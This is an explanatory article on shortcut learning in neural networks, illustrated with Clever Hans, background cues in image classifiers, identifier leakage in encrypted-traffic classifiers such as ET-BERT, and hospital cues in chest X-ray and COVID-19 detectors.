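# Shortcut learning and irrelevant inputs in neural networks, and why shared encoders may fail to ignore them

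## What is shortcut learning, and when is an input irrelevant?

Shortcut learning happens when a trained system gets right answers for the wrong reason. It relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer during training, so it makes mistakes when the two no longer occur together. Computer scientists study the problem mainly in neural networks. They often explain it with the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's body language.

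In Berlin in the early 1900s, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to count, add, read and keep track of the calendar, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people found no trickery. In experiments reported in *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. When shown numerals on cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of trials if the questioner knew it and in 8% if nobody present did. When wearing large blinders, he was right 89% of the time with the questioner in view and 6% of the time without. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward very slightly after posing a problem and jerked their heads up slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started and stopped tapping in response to these movements,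 and Pfungst could get any answer he wanted by making them deliberately.

Nobody had taught Hans to cheat, but he got bread, carrot or sugar for a right answer whether he used arithmetic or watched the questioner's head. The ordinary exhibitions could not expose this because the questioner was always present and knew the answer. Weak tests did not expose it either. With smaller, badly fitting blinders, Hans still did well in many trials, and a Berlin newspaper reported that covering his eyes made no difference.

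### From the horse to the network

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. Most later work cites this definition. To make a standard benchmark, researchers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so that both come from the same distribution. A shortcut does well on that test set but fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data.

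Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to sort pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: sorting by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. The network learned to sort by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people want the model for.

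In the most familiar example, a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports that the network then misclassifies easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. If 95 of 100 images, half cows and half camels, show the animal on its expected background, the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" classifies 95 correctly without using any information about the animals. The same rule gets 5 right if 95 of the animals are on the unexpected background, and 50 if the backgrounds are split evenly. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) made this example into a synthetic benchmark, in which the expected background appears 95%, 97% or 99% of the time and the background signal is a hundred times larger than the animal signal.

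Suppose a second rule uses the animal's shape, and blur and bad angles limit its score to 90% on all of these sets. Anyone who chooses between the two rules by their scores on the familiar test will pick the background rule.

### A definition by conditional dependence

The same example shows what the formal definition is getting at. Write $c$ for the core feature (the shape, as well as one can make it out), $s$ for the spurious feature (the background) and $y$ for the label. In a form that Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, set out, $s$ is spurious if

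$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c, s) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c) \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{use}}(y \mid c, s) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid c).$$

Once the core feature is known, the spurious feature still adds information about the label in training, but not in use. Suppose an animal in the training set above has a shape that looks like a cow's. The probability that it is a cow is 90%. If it stands on grass, the probability rises to 99.4%, and if it stands on sand, it drops to 32%, assuming the errors in shape and background are independent of each other. The most accurate rule on the training data therefore classifies a cow-shaped animal on sand as a camel. If both animals appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the probability would be 90% on either one, so the background would add no information.

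The definition misses two cases. If the shape were perfectly legible, $c$ alone would determine the label, so the background would add no information even in training and would not count as spurious. Networks can still come to depend on it. If the correlation reverses at test time, as in the set where the rule scored 5%, the background is still informative there, but with the opposite meaning, so the second condition fails. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a looser definition that covers both cases. A feature is core if its distribution given the label, $P(c \mid y)$, is the same in training and test, and spurious if that distribution changes. Under this definition, however, a change unrelated to the label can also make a feature spurious. For example, a new camera that darkens every picture would make brightness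 a spurious feature.

Shortcut learning has no single accepted definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three existing definitions of a shortcut: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data shifts, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. The paper adds a fourth, which compares two features using pairs of examples where they conflict. Under this fourth definition, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some kind of shortcut, provided the task has a core feature. That seems too broad to be of much use in diagnosis.

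For most purposes, it is enough to divide features into three kinds. A core feature helps predict the label both in training and when the model is used. A spurious feature helps predict the label in the training data but not when the model is used. An uninformative feature carries no information about the label, even in the population from which the training data come.

### Four kinds of input that a model should not need

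Grass behind a cow is a background detail that happens to correlate with the label. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much such details can affect accuracy, using pictures from twenty motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from cameras it had trained on and 41% from new cameras in the same region, with the same species. Scenery can't be the whole explanation, because the error still rose from 8% to 20% when they cropped each picture to a box around the animal. Cropping removes most of the landscape but keeps the lighting, camera type and angle, so "background" has to include those too.

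An explicit identifier is a value that names a record, person, device or session, such as a patient number or an IP address, which identifies a machine on a network. Identifiers matter particularly in traffic classification, where a model has to tell which application or website produced a stream of encrypted data. A server's address may reveal the answer in one collection of recordings but become useless once the operator reassigns addresses. In one test in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026), the traffic model ET-BERT scored 85% with source and destination identifiers left in the data and 60% without them. An address can still be a legitimate input. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a design choice whether to hide the address to force the model to generalise, or keep it and accept a model tailored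 to one network.

A semi-random attribute is harder to spot. (An attribute is one named field of a record, such as a table column or a field in a packet header.) Its value starts as a random draw and then stays constant, or changes slowly, within one person, device or session. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the sequence number in TCP, a protocol that splits data into packets and keeps them in order. The two machines in a connection each pick a random starting number, and later packets carry numbers close to those. A single sequence number looks like noise, but two packets with neighbouring numbers almost certainly belong to the same connection. Together, the sequence and acknowledgement numbers give each connection about 64 random bits, which is more than enough to act as a hidden identifier.

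*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for suspicious fields in 19 public network traffic datasets and sorts them in much the same way. It distinguishes three groups: identifiers that leak the label, "relative artifacts" whose absolute values reflect one machine or session, and low-level protocol fields that vary with the recording environment, much like the grass.

Pure noise is a new random value for every record, such as static in a sensor. Li and colleagues define it by comparing pairs of examples. Whether two examples share a noise value must have zero covariance with whether they share a label. A constant input is also uninformative. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a rule that answers "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel. The rule fails because every star and every moon contains white pixels.

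### Broken correlations and chance patterns

The term "shortcut learning" is often used for two different failures. In the first, a model relies on a feature that predicted the label in the training population, and performs worse when that relationship no longer holds. The second is ordinary overfitting, where the model fits a coincidence in a feature that never had any signal.

We can attach 1,000 random bits to each of the 100 animal pictures, with every bit set by a fair coin toss. Any given bit will match the label in about 50 of the pictures, give or take 5, but the best-matching bit will match in about 65. A rule built on that bit scores 65% on the training pictures and 50% on all others, including new pictures by the same photographers. With 10,000 training pictures, the best-matching bit matches less than 52% of the time, while the grass rule still scores 95%.

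A random test set reveals that a model relies on an input bit that matched the training labels by chance, but not that it relies on grass, which is correlated with the label in the test set too. More data of the same sort weakens the chance correlation but not the one with grass. A model can have both problems, and an explanation of why networks overfit noise need not explain why they rely on backgrounds rather than animals.

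Semi-random attributes can fall on either side of this line, depending on how the researcher divides the data. If packets are divided at random, most connections will have some packets in the training set and some in the test set, so a model that has memorised which sequence numbers go with which website will score well. An entity-disjoint split, in which no person, device or session appears in both sets, keeps all the packets of a connection on the same side. The test packets then carry numbers from ranges the model has never seen with a label, so the memorised numbers are useless and the score drops. The same trained model could therefore appear skilled under a random split and overfitted under a disjoint one.

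### Encoders, decoders and shared weights

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights or parameters. It is often convenient to cut it in two. The encoder turns the raw input $x$ into a vector, a list of numbers also known as an embedding or representation. The decoder, or prediction head, turns that vector into a prediction. With $\theta$ and $\phi$ for the weights of the two parts,

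$$\hat{y} = d_\phi(e_\theta(x)).$$

Usage varies a little. Zhao and colleagues reserve "decoder" for a part used only in preliminary training and call the part that outputs the label a "classification head".

Training usually works by gradient descent. The weights start out random. A loss function measures how far the predictions on a batch of examples are from the labels, and calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the loss. Each weight then takes a small step that way,

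$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size; $\phi$ moves by the same rule. Over many thousands of steps the predictions improve. The loss counts errors and nothing else, so a cow recognised by its grass reduces it just as much as a cow recognised by its shape. The choice between them isn't neutral in practice, since gradient descent tends to favour simple features, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one small network.

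A network ignores an input if its prediction stays the same whatever value that input takes. The encoder can produce a vector that doesn't vary with that input, or it can pass the information on to a decoder that doesn't use it.

Weight sharing means using the same weights in several places. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a network could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons, though elsewhere in the same paper they say only that convolutions make location harder to use. Sharing helps in this case because position is irrelevant in every picture. It can cause problems when the weights are shared across attributes, such as the age and customer number columns of a table. If each column has its own weight, training can set the customer number's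 weight to zero to ignore it, but if both columns share one weight, setting it to zero removes age as well. Real shared encoders are more sophisticated than a single weight, and how much of this difficulty remains in them is disputed. The same question arises when one encoder is used for several datasets and an input that matters in one is irrelevant in another.

Many encoders are also trained in two stages. During pretraining, the encoder learns from unlabelled data, for instance by filling in masked parts of the input. Developers then attach a prediction head and train on labelled examples, with the encoder either frozen or fine-tuned. If they freeze it, only the head learns, so the head must learn to ignore any irrelevant input that the encoder doesn't already ignore. If they fine-tune it, the encoder's weights change along with the head's. Fine-tuning often scores better, but Zhao and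 colleagues warn that with a lot of labelled data it can overwrite what the encoder learned in pretraining and leave the model relying on shortcuts. They therefore recommend freezing the encoder when testing whether pretraining produced a useful representation. All the earlier traffic classifiers they reviewed had been fine-tuned.

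## Do models really read identifiers instead of the signal? The case of encrypted network traffic

Network traffic makes it unusually easy to be certain which inputs a model should ignore, because public standards define every field in a packet's header, including those that a computer fills with random values. A random value has nothing to do with which website produced the packet. If a classifier gets worse when researchers swap one random value for another, it was using the value as an identifier.

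### What a packet gives away

Each packet begins with headers, which hold the addresses and other details needed for delivery. The payload, such as a piece of a web page, follows. Browsers and apps usually encrypt the payload with a protocol called TLS, but the outer headers stay readable because the network needs them. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on traffic classifiers, defines a flow as the packets that share five header values: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. A port is a number that directs a packet to the right program on a machine. Zhao and colleagues count both directions of a conversation as one flow.

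To build a labelled dataset, researchers typically visit a website or run an application, record the traffic, and label every packet with the name of that website or application, even packets that only acknowledge receipt and have no payload. The classifier then has to predict the label from a single packet or from several packets of one flow.

Addresses and ports are explicit flow identifiers. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) examined how far applications can be identified from ports alone in ISCX-VPN, a widely used collection of traffic recordings. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol occurred in no other application, and 78% of its packets carried one of these unique combinations. Developers have long known about this problem, and many remove or randomise addresses and ports before training.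 But none of the classifiers that Wickramasinghe and colleagues reviewed masked the header fields that identify a flow implicitly.

### How two random numbers name a flow

A TCP packet's sequence number tracks how many bytes its sender has sent, and its acknowledgement number tracks how many it has received. Both are 32-bit numbers, so they range from 0 to about 4.3 billion. Each machine starts counting its sent bytes from a random value, so if neither sends more than a million bytes, these numbers stay within a million of the two starting values throughout the flow.

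Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 flows. The probability that one particular other flow starts within a million of yours, on one of the two numbers, is

$$p = \frac{2 \times 10^6}{2^{32}} \approx 0.00047.$$

Among the 999 other flows, an average of $999p \approx 0.47$ start this close, and the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^{999} \approx 0.37$, so one number is an unreliable identifier. But the chance that any other flow is this close on both numbers is only about $999p^2 \approx 0.0002$. Even across all 499,500 pairs of flows, the chance of at least one such match is about one in ten.

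A classifier could exploit this by finding the training packet with the nearest pair of numbers and copying its label. This works only if the training set contains at least one packet from the same flow. If researchers randomly assign 80% of packets to training, the chance of this is 96% for a test packet from a three-packet flow and 99.8% for one from a five-packet flow.

Other fields can also reveal which flow a packet belongs to. Many TCP packets include a timestamp from the sender's clock and an echo of the other machine's timestamp. Packets sent within a few seconds of each other share the leading digits of both. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also point to the IP identification number, which starts at a random value and counts upwards, and the header checksum, which is similar for neighbouring packets of similar length.

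### From 98% to 28%

*ET-BERT* (2022) introduced a traffic model based on the language model BERT and reported the best results at the time on five encrypted traffic classification tasks. Other groups followed with YaTC and NetMamba, which treat the packets of a flow as rows of an image, and with TrafficFormer and netFound, which are closer to ET-BERT. Published accuracies reached 98%.

Zhao and colleagues retested all five alongside their own model, Pcap-Encoder, on three public datasets. ISCX-VPN covers 16 applications, such as Gmail and Vimeo. USTC-TFC covers ten ordinary applications and ten kinds of malware. CSTNET-TLS1.3 covers visits to 120 websites, and was the hardest task. That dataset's publishers had removed the opening messages of each connection, including the one that can contain the website's name in plain text.

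The earlier work on classifying single packets had used a per-packet split, which divides packets at random. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a per-flow split, which keeps each flow on one side. They tested each model with its encoder frozen and with the whole network fine-tuned. The accuracies for single packets on the 120-website task, in per cent, were:

| Model | Per-flow, frozen | Per-flow, fine-tuned | Per-packet, frozen | Per-packet, fine-tuned |
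|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 10.9 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 97.4 |
| YaTC | 15.5 | 36.6 | 26.8 | 98.2 |
| NetMamba | 8.8 | 40.7 | 13.5 | 97.4 |
| TrafficFormer | 29.7 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 86.0 |
| netFound | 1.9 | 39.9 | 10.8 | 71.0 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 71.0 | 77.3 | 85.7 | 88.6 |

Random guessing would score 0.8%. The five earlier models came close to their published scores only with a per-packet split and fine-tuning. Scores stayed much higher on easier tasks. With a per-flow split and a frozen encoder, all six models scored above 97% at identifying whether a packet came from malware.

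In the last column, netFound and TrafficFormer have the two lowest scores. According to Wang and colleagues, these two models remove or randomise fields such as sequence numbers and timestamps, while YaTC, NetMamba and ET-BERT remove only addresses or lower-level headers. One would expect this pattern if sequence numbers and timestamps caused the high scores.

The two set-ups differed in the balance of their training data as well as in the split. For the per-flow runs, Zhao and colleagues cut every class in the training set down to the size of the smallest. When they went back to the original unbalanced proportions on a version of the task that classifies whole flows, ET-BERT's score rose, so some of the drop from 97% to 28% may come from the change in training data.

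Their next experiment avoids this problem because it keeps the per-packet split throughout. They randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets for the fine-tuned ET-BERT, and its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. The drop overstates how much the model needed those fields, since a random sequence number can mislead it by pointing to the wrong flow. When Zhao and colleagues removed the fields from the training packets as well, accuracy was 52.2%. The model was then using other patterns, some of which they believe were also leaks.

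### Identifiers that stand in for one another

Cherepanov and colleagues got a similar result on ISCX-VPN with a convolutional network that took the first 600 bytes of each packet, with the addresses masked. The network scored 93.6%, and a set of decision trees that received only the two ports and the sequence number scored 93.3%. Masking the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers at test time cut the network's accuracy to 50.2%, but a network trained without those fields scored 91.1%. The original network depended on these fields even though it could have learned to do nearly as well without them. The patterns that the second network used instead may have been real properties of the applications or more leaks, such as timestamps.

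Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 experiments in which they hid parts of the input from ET-BERT or YaTC and retrained the model each time. They used ten classes from CSTNET-TLS1.3 and ten from CipherSpectrum, a newer dataset of their own. Averaged over twelve ways of preparing the data, randomising the hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports lowered ET-BERT's accuracy from 96% to 51% and YaTC's from 90% to 62%. Also randomising sequence numbers and similar fields lowered accuracy by only another five or six points on average, so these implicit identifiers look fairly minor.

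In the single-packet tests on CSTNET-TLS1.3, however, ET-BERT scored 97% without the explicit identifiers. It scored 96% when Wickramasinghe and colleagues also hid the sequence and acknowledgement numbers, IP identification number and checksum, and 94% when they instead hid the window size and the TCP options, which include the timestamps. When they hid both groups of fields, accuracy dropped to 83%. These results suggest that each group can largely replace the other, so an experiment that removes one field at a time will underestimate how much the model depends on identifiers.

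### Which fields go with the label

BiasSeeker, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, looks for suspicious fields before anyone trains a model. For each header field $X$ and label $Y$, it computes their mutual information $I(X;Y)$, a measure of how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. A field with many distinct values can score highly by chance, so the tool uses an adjusted version,

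$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]$ is the average mutual information after shuffling the labels at random. If a field had a different value in every packet, it would determine the label perfectly within the dataset, but it would do so after any shuffle too. Its adjusted score would be zero. An address that appears in a thousand packets from one website and in no others scores well above zero, because shuffling breaks the link.

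Semi-random attributes such as sequence numbers are therefore harder for the tool to flag. An exact sequence number is close to unique, so the tool flags it only when it groups nearby values together. The tool also scores one field at a time, but a sequence number is most informative when combined with the acknowledgement number.

Wang and colleagues sorted the highest-scoring fields from their 19 datasets by hand into their three groups. The identifiers that leak the label include addresses, ports and the website name, which a browser may send unencrypted. The relative artifacts are sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps, whose differences between packets do carry meaning. The low-level fields include the TCP window size, which is the amount of data a machine is ready to receive. For the same applications, the window-size distribution differed greatly between a fast, stable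 network and a slow one that lost packets, with a divergence of 2.36 compared with 0.05 for packet length.

Addresses and ports scored highly in all three kinds of task, but the other suspicious fields varied. In datasets of VPN traffic, addresses and ports dominated. In malware datasets, hardware addresses and the window size stood out, and the absolute timestamp was much more informative about the label than the time elapsed since the start of the flow. This may be because researchers often record one class at a time, so the timestamp shows which batch a packet came from, a problem Cherepanov and colleagues raise for traffic datasets in general. In datasets for identifying encrypted applications, the suspicious fields were a mix of TLS details, sequence numbers and timestamps.

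Masking these fields had less effect than their scores might suggest. Wang and colleagues tested NetMamba and a decision tree on six of the datasets, split by flow. Replacing addresses and ports with zeros lowered NetMamba's accuracy on every dataset, by 1.4 to 10.3 points. Zeroing the sequence and acknowledgement numbers changed its accuracy by less than 2.5 points on five datasets, and raised it on two of those. On the sixth, which was recorded through the Surfshark VPN, NetMamba's accuracy fell from 96% to 86%, but the decision tree's fell by only about one point.

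### Is the split to blame?

These results may reflect careless testing rather than a property of neural networks. If the test set contains packets from flows that also appear with their labels in the training set, matching a packet to its flow is the best strategy available, and any competent learning algorithm will find it. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the per-packet split of the 120-website task. It scored 98.9% with all header fields and 92.6% without the addresses. Without them, the sequence and acknowledgement numbers were among its most important inputs. A random forest has no encoder and no shared weights, so neither can be necessary for this shortcut.

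The objection also explains why sequence numbers mattered so little in most of Wang and colleagues' tests. Those tests kept each flow entirely in either the training set or the test set, so memorising sequence numbers did not help.

The difficulty of the task also explains much of why the per-flow scores are low. One per-flow measure is macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight. The five earlier models, fine-tuned but without access to the true addresses, scored between 21.5 and 38.9. Three kinds of tree-based model without the addresses scored between 39.4 and 41.3. The best networks therefore came close to what simple methods could get from the headers, so a single packet may not contain much more usable information. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same five networks several packets from each flow, still with a per-flow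 split, fine-tuned accuracy on the 120 websites ranged from 55.3% for ET-BERT to 90.8% for netFound.

The objection is right about where the 98% came from. But a training set divided by flow still contains many packets from each flow, all with the same label, so a network can reduce its training loss by memorising their sequence numbers, even though this no longer improves its test score. When Zhao and colleagues randomised three kinds of field in the test packets, ET-BERT failed on packets it had classified almost perfectly with those fields intact, although it could have learned a rule that scored 52% without them.

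A per-flow split doesn't remove every leak either, since different flows can involve the same machines. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points just by increasing the overlap in source addresses between the training and test sets from none to complete. With identifiers masked, the same change raised accuracy by only about 8 points. Some newer work, such as *NetCoFi* (2026), both splits the data by flow and clears the address and port fields.

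### What the frozen encoders add

The frozen-encoder results show that ET-BERT learned most of the shortcut from labelled data during fine-tuning, when its encoder's weights could change. In the per-packet split, the input contained fields that would have identified the flow, yet a prediction head trained on the frozen encoder scored only 17.5%, compared with 97.4% after fine-tuning. The frozen encoder's vectors had either lost the sequence and acknowledgement numbers in those fields or held them in a form that the small head could not use.

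Zhao and colleagues also examined the vectors directly by finding each packet's five nearest neighbours and counting how many came from the same website. With the frozen encoder, 71% of packets had no neighbour from their own website. Fine-tuning regrouped the vectors by website, so that 97% of packets had all five neighbours from their own.

Pretraining made almost no difference to that outcome. When Zhao and colleagues replaced ET-BERT's pretrained weights with random ones and fine-tuned it on the per-packet split, it scored 97.1%, compared with 97.4% for the pretrained version. Fine-tuned scores on a leaky split would not, alone, have revealed that the pretraining was useless.

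TrafficFormer's frozen score, by contrast, rose from 29.7% with a per-flow split to 53.3% with a per-packet split, so its encoder does seem to pass on some information about which flow a packet belongs to. Its pretraining includes predicting whether packets come from the same flow and in what order. Sequence numbers would obviously help with that, so this kind of pretraining may teach an encoder to preserve identifiers, although nobody has tested this directly.

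### Why guessing hidden bytes teaches so little

Most of these encoders learned by filling in hidden parts of packets. The same method works well for text because the surrounding words help predict a missing one. Good encryption removes this relationship between a byte and its neighbours. If each byte is equally likely to take any of its 256 values whatever its neighbours are, the best prediction gives every value a probability of 1/256. The expected loss is then $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits per byte, and no change to the weights can lower it.

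*Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* reports that the mutual information between nearby encrypted bytes is close to zero in three sets of recorded traffic. Bytes in the readable parts of the payload, such as TLS record headers, do depend on each other, most strongly when they are adjacent.

Some developers had argued that imperfect encryption leaves patterns in the payload that a network can learn. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested this by giving the models only encrypted payload. With ten classes, where guessing scores 10%, ET-BERT scored 12% and YaTC 30%. Replacing the encrypted bytes with random ones did not change either score, so the models had learned only from the payload's length. Replacing every byte with the same constant made that length easier to detect, which raised YaTC to 39% but left ET-BERT at 12%.

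The belief that encrypted traffic contains hidden patterns may have come from old data. Wickramasinghe and colleagues classed 98.9% of the sessions in ISCX-VPN and 94.7% of those in USTC-TFC as unencrypted, so a model that appeared to find such patterns could have been reading plain text.

Even where there is something to learn, the pretraining task can be badly designed. ET-BERT cuts a packet into overlapping two-byte units, so the bytes *a, b, c, d* become *ab, bc, cd*. If training hides *bc*, the model can copy *b* from *ab* and *c* from *cd*. YaTC hides larger patches and penalises the squared error of its guesses, so it can keep the error low by guessing the average byte value, and its reconstructions are mostly close to that average. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* introduces ByteBERT, which has the same network design and training schedule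 as ET-BERT but treats each byte as a separate unit. On the 120 websites, with whole flows and masked identifiers, this raised the macro-F1 of the frozen encoder from 11.5 to 48.9.

### Encoders that learn from the headers

Zhao and colleagues designed Pcap-Encoder to use the headers and ignore the payload. They trained the language model T5 first to reconstruct whole packets from a single vector, and then to answer eight kinds of question about a packet, such as what its destination address is or whether its checksum is correct. After both stages of training, the frozen encoder scored 71.0% on single packets from the 120 websites, compared with 8.5% for the original T5. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Pcap-Encoder is the only model they tested that provides a useful representation.

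Their own ablation weakens that conclusion. Removing the payload barely changed the frozen encoder's macro-F1, from 63.7 to 63.6, as they intended, but removing the IP addresses cut it to 13.0. TrafficFormer, whose inputs always had randomised addresses, scored 24.0 with a frozen encoder. On the 16 applications in ISCX-VPN, removing the addresses also cut Pcap-Encoder's score from 71.0 to 52.5, below TrafficFormer's 54.4. Pcap-Encoder's lead over TrafficFormer thus came from an explicit identifier that the other models could not use. Its training encouraged it to keep that identifier, since answering two of the eight questions required the source and destination addresses.

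Given the same information, including the addresses, the three simple tree-based models scored between 78.0 and 82.4 on the 120 websites. They scored higher than Pcap-Encoder even after it was fine-tuned (69.2), and they ran much faster.

Pcap-Encoder's score also varies widely between studies. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports an accuracy of 7.1% for the frozen encoder on flows from the 120 websites, while Zhao and colleagues reported 71.3%. Different treatment of the addresses could explain some of the gap, but so could other differences in data preparation.

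*Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* gives better evidence that pretraining can help without identifiers. Its model, AlignTraffic, combines ByteBERT with a second encoder. The paper masks the addresses and ports and divides the data by flow. With the first five packets of each flow as input, the fine-tuned model reached a macro-F1 of 89.2 on the 120 websites, compared with 58.5 for the best tree-based model. Most of the useful payload information was in the first packet, which can contain a readable part of the server's reply when a connection opens. Shuffling that packet's payload lowered accuracy from 90% to 61%, while shuffling the payloads of the other four lowered it by about one point.

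That reply reflects how the server is set up, so it may be a more stable clue than a random sequence number, though an operator can change it too. Most packets don't contain it. When AlignTraffic classified packets one at a time, its macro-F1 was 25.0, while the tree-based models reached 63.7.

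## Where else has it been found, and do recent large models still do it?

No published standard marks any of an X-ray's pixels as random, so researchers have to find out by experiment which parts of the picture a model should ignore. If a network can learn to tell which hospital took an X-ray, the picture contains that information, but this does not show that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the information, or change how strongly it correlates with the disease in the training data, and see what happens to the diagnosis.

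### Chest X-rays and the hospitals that took them

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient care network in Indiana, all in the United States. Labels taken from radiologists' reports gave pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to move. The Mount Sinai labels also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

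A convolutional network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The combined score can be higher than both because it also counts pairs of pictures from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. A rule that looks only at the hospital ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia picture is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, and it ties if both are from the same place. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

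$$0.91 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.91 \times 0.20 + 0.09 \times 0.80) \approx 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule, which ignores the patient's lungs entirely.

A separate network identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH pictures and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai pictures. One cue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH picture were each enough to identify the source with near certainty. These results show only that the pictures contained information about their source.

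The evidence of reliance comes from five training sets that Zech and colleagues built. Each had 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
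| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at those two hospitals, with no gain in Indiana. The network was therefore using the hospital as a spurious feature. It is less certain whether this made the network worse in Indiana, because the data from there contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the error margins are wide. The original network, trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai data, scored 0.815 in Indiana. That is well below its 0.931 at the two training hospitals, but networks trained on a single hospital scored only 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana. Pooling the data may even have helped there, although the 0.931 overstated how well the network would do.

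Using images from only one hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency department images from inpatient ones without error, and the two departments had different pneumonia rates. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its files with black and white reversed.

Some cues predict a disease at every hospital but appear only after treatment has begun. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, which then shows up in the X-ray. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that detects tubes could score well on archived X-rays from any hospital and then miss emergency patients who have not yet had a tube inserted. *RoentMod* (2026) lists three well-established causes of shortcuts in medical imaging: devices such as these tubes, differences between institutions or departments, and traits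 such as age, sex and body size, which networks can estimate from an X-ray.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their positive cases often came from one source and their negative cases from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data split the same way, with 408 positive X-rays from a repository that had gathered them from scientific publications and websites, and negative ones from the NIH collection. When tested on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models did no better, including a logistic regression on the features of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

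DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays. Swapping the left-or-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative one and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect on either X-ray. Moving a COVID-negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits show that the network relied on markers and posture, which are spurious features, though each result comes from only one X-ray or one pair.

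The networks' remaining performance in Valencia may not have depended on the lungs either. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative cases in the Spanish data, so a network can use the same shortcut to score well at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance.

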